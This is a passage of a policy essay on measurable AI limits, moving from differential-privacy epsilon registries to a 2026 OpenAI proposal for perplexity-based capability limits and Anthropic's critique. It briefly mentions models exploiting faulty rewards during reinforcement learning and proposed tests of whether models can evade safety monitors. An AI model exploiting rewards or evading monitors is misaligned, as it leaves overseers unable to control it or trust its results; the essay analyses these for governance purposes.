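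Still, publishing the number improved the debate. For the 2010 census, the bureau protected people by swapping some households' records between areas. It kept the swapping rate secret, so outsiders could not calculate how much the swapping distorted the data or how well it protected anyone. In 2021 they could calculate both, which gave them something specific to dispute. This is the best evidence for the accountability argument, although the census is a public agency's work and a company might respond to the same pressure by publishing less.

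Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed in 2019 that organizations publish their values of ε in a shared "Epsilon Registry". They had interviewed people who used differential privacy in practice and found no consensus on how to choose ε. Each entry in the registry would include the organization's reasons for its value, so that others could learn from the choice or criticize it.

In 2017, researchers examining how Apple collected usage data from Macs found that each item a computer sent had an ε of 1 or 2, but that the total could reach 16 in a day. A registry that listed only the per-item figure would have made the system look far more private than it was. A registry for safety filters would mislead in the same way if it listed the miss rate for single requests but not how many attempts a user gets.

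### Perplexity as a limit on capability

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit, based on perplexity, which developers already track in training. Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Pretraining, the first stage of training, consists of lowering the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

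On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. On November 30, in OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

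Limits on pretraining loss or perplexity restrict capability rather than harm. Pretraining loss is a property of the base model, so it stays the same whatever the developer does afterward. Versions of Olmo 3 trained from the same base model gave unsafe answers between 3.0% and 55.7% of the time, yet a perplexity limit would treat them all alike. In Pachocki's proposal, the safety requirement would have to come from the condition for passing a limit, which is a milestone in the company's ability to understand and monitor its models. Nobody has yet quantified that milestone.

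The statement also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Stephen Downes (2026), in a brief commentary under the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair to this version, since nobody can relax or break a limit with no specified value. It is too harsh on changeable limits in general, because a limit still binds until someone relaxes it, and others can see when that happens.

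The value chosen for the loss limit would matter a great deal. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A limit set 0.1 below today's loss would be reached in less than eight months at the new rate, compared with four and a half years at the old one.

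Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, because loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which now produces much of a model's ability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this objection. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

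| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but not an upper bound.

Kaplan also expected companies to respond to such a limit by doing more reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which could be less safe. Models learn to exploit faulty rewards during reinforcement learning, so a limit meant to improve safety could shift effort toward riskier training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

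Loss is also easy to game. Companies normally try to lower it, but under a limit they would want it to look high, and it is simple to make a model worse at one test. A developer could leave text resembling the test data out of pretraining and teach the same skills later. Loss figures are hard to compare even when no one games them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores depend on how a model splits text into tokens and on its training data. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, so a rival couldn't repeat the test. Mowshowitz still favors publishing the scores, because the trend within one company's models is informative.

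Kaplan proposed replacing the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify these measures. The evasion tests come closest to a safety requirement, since a developer could state how often a model may evade a given monitor and then count how often it does. As with OpenAI's proposal, someone would still have to choose that number.
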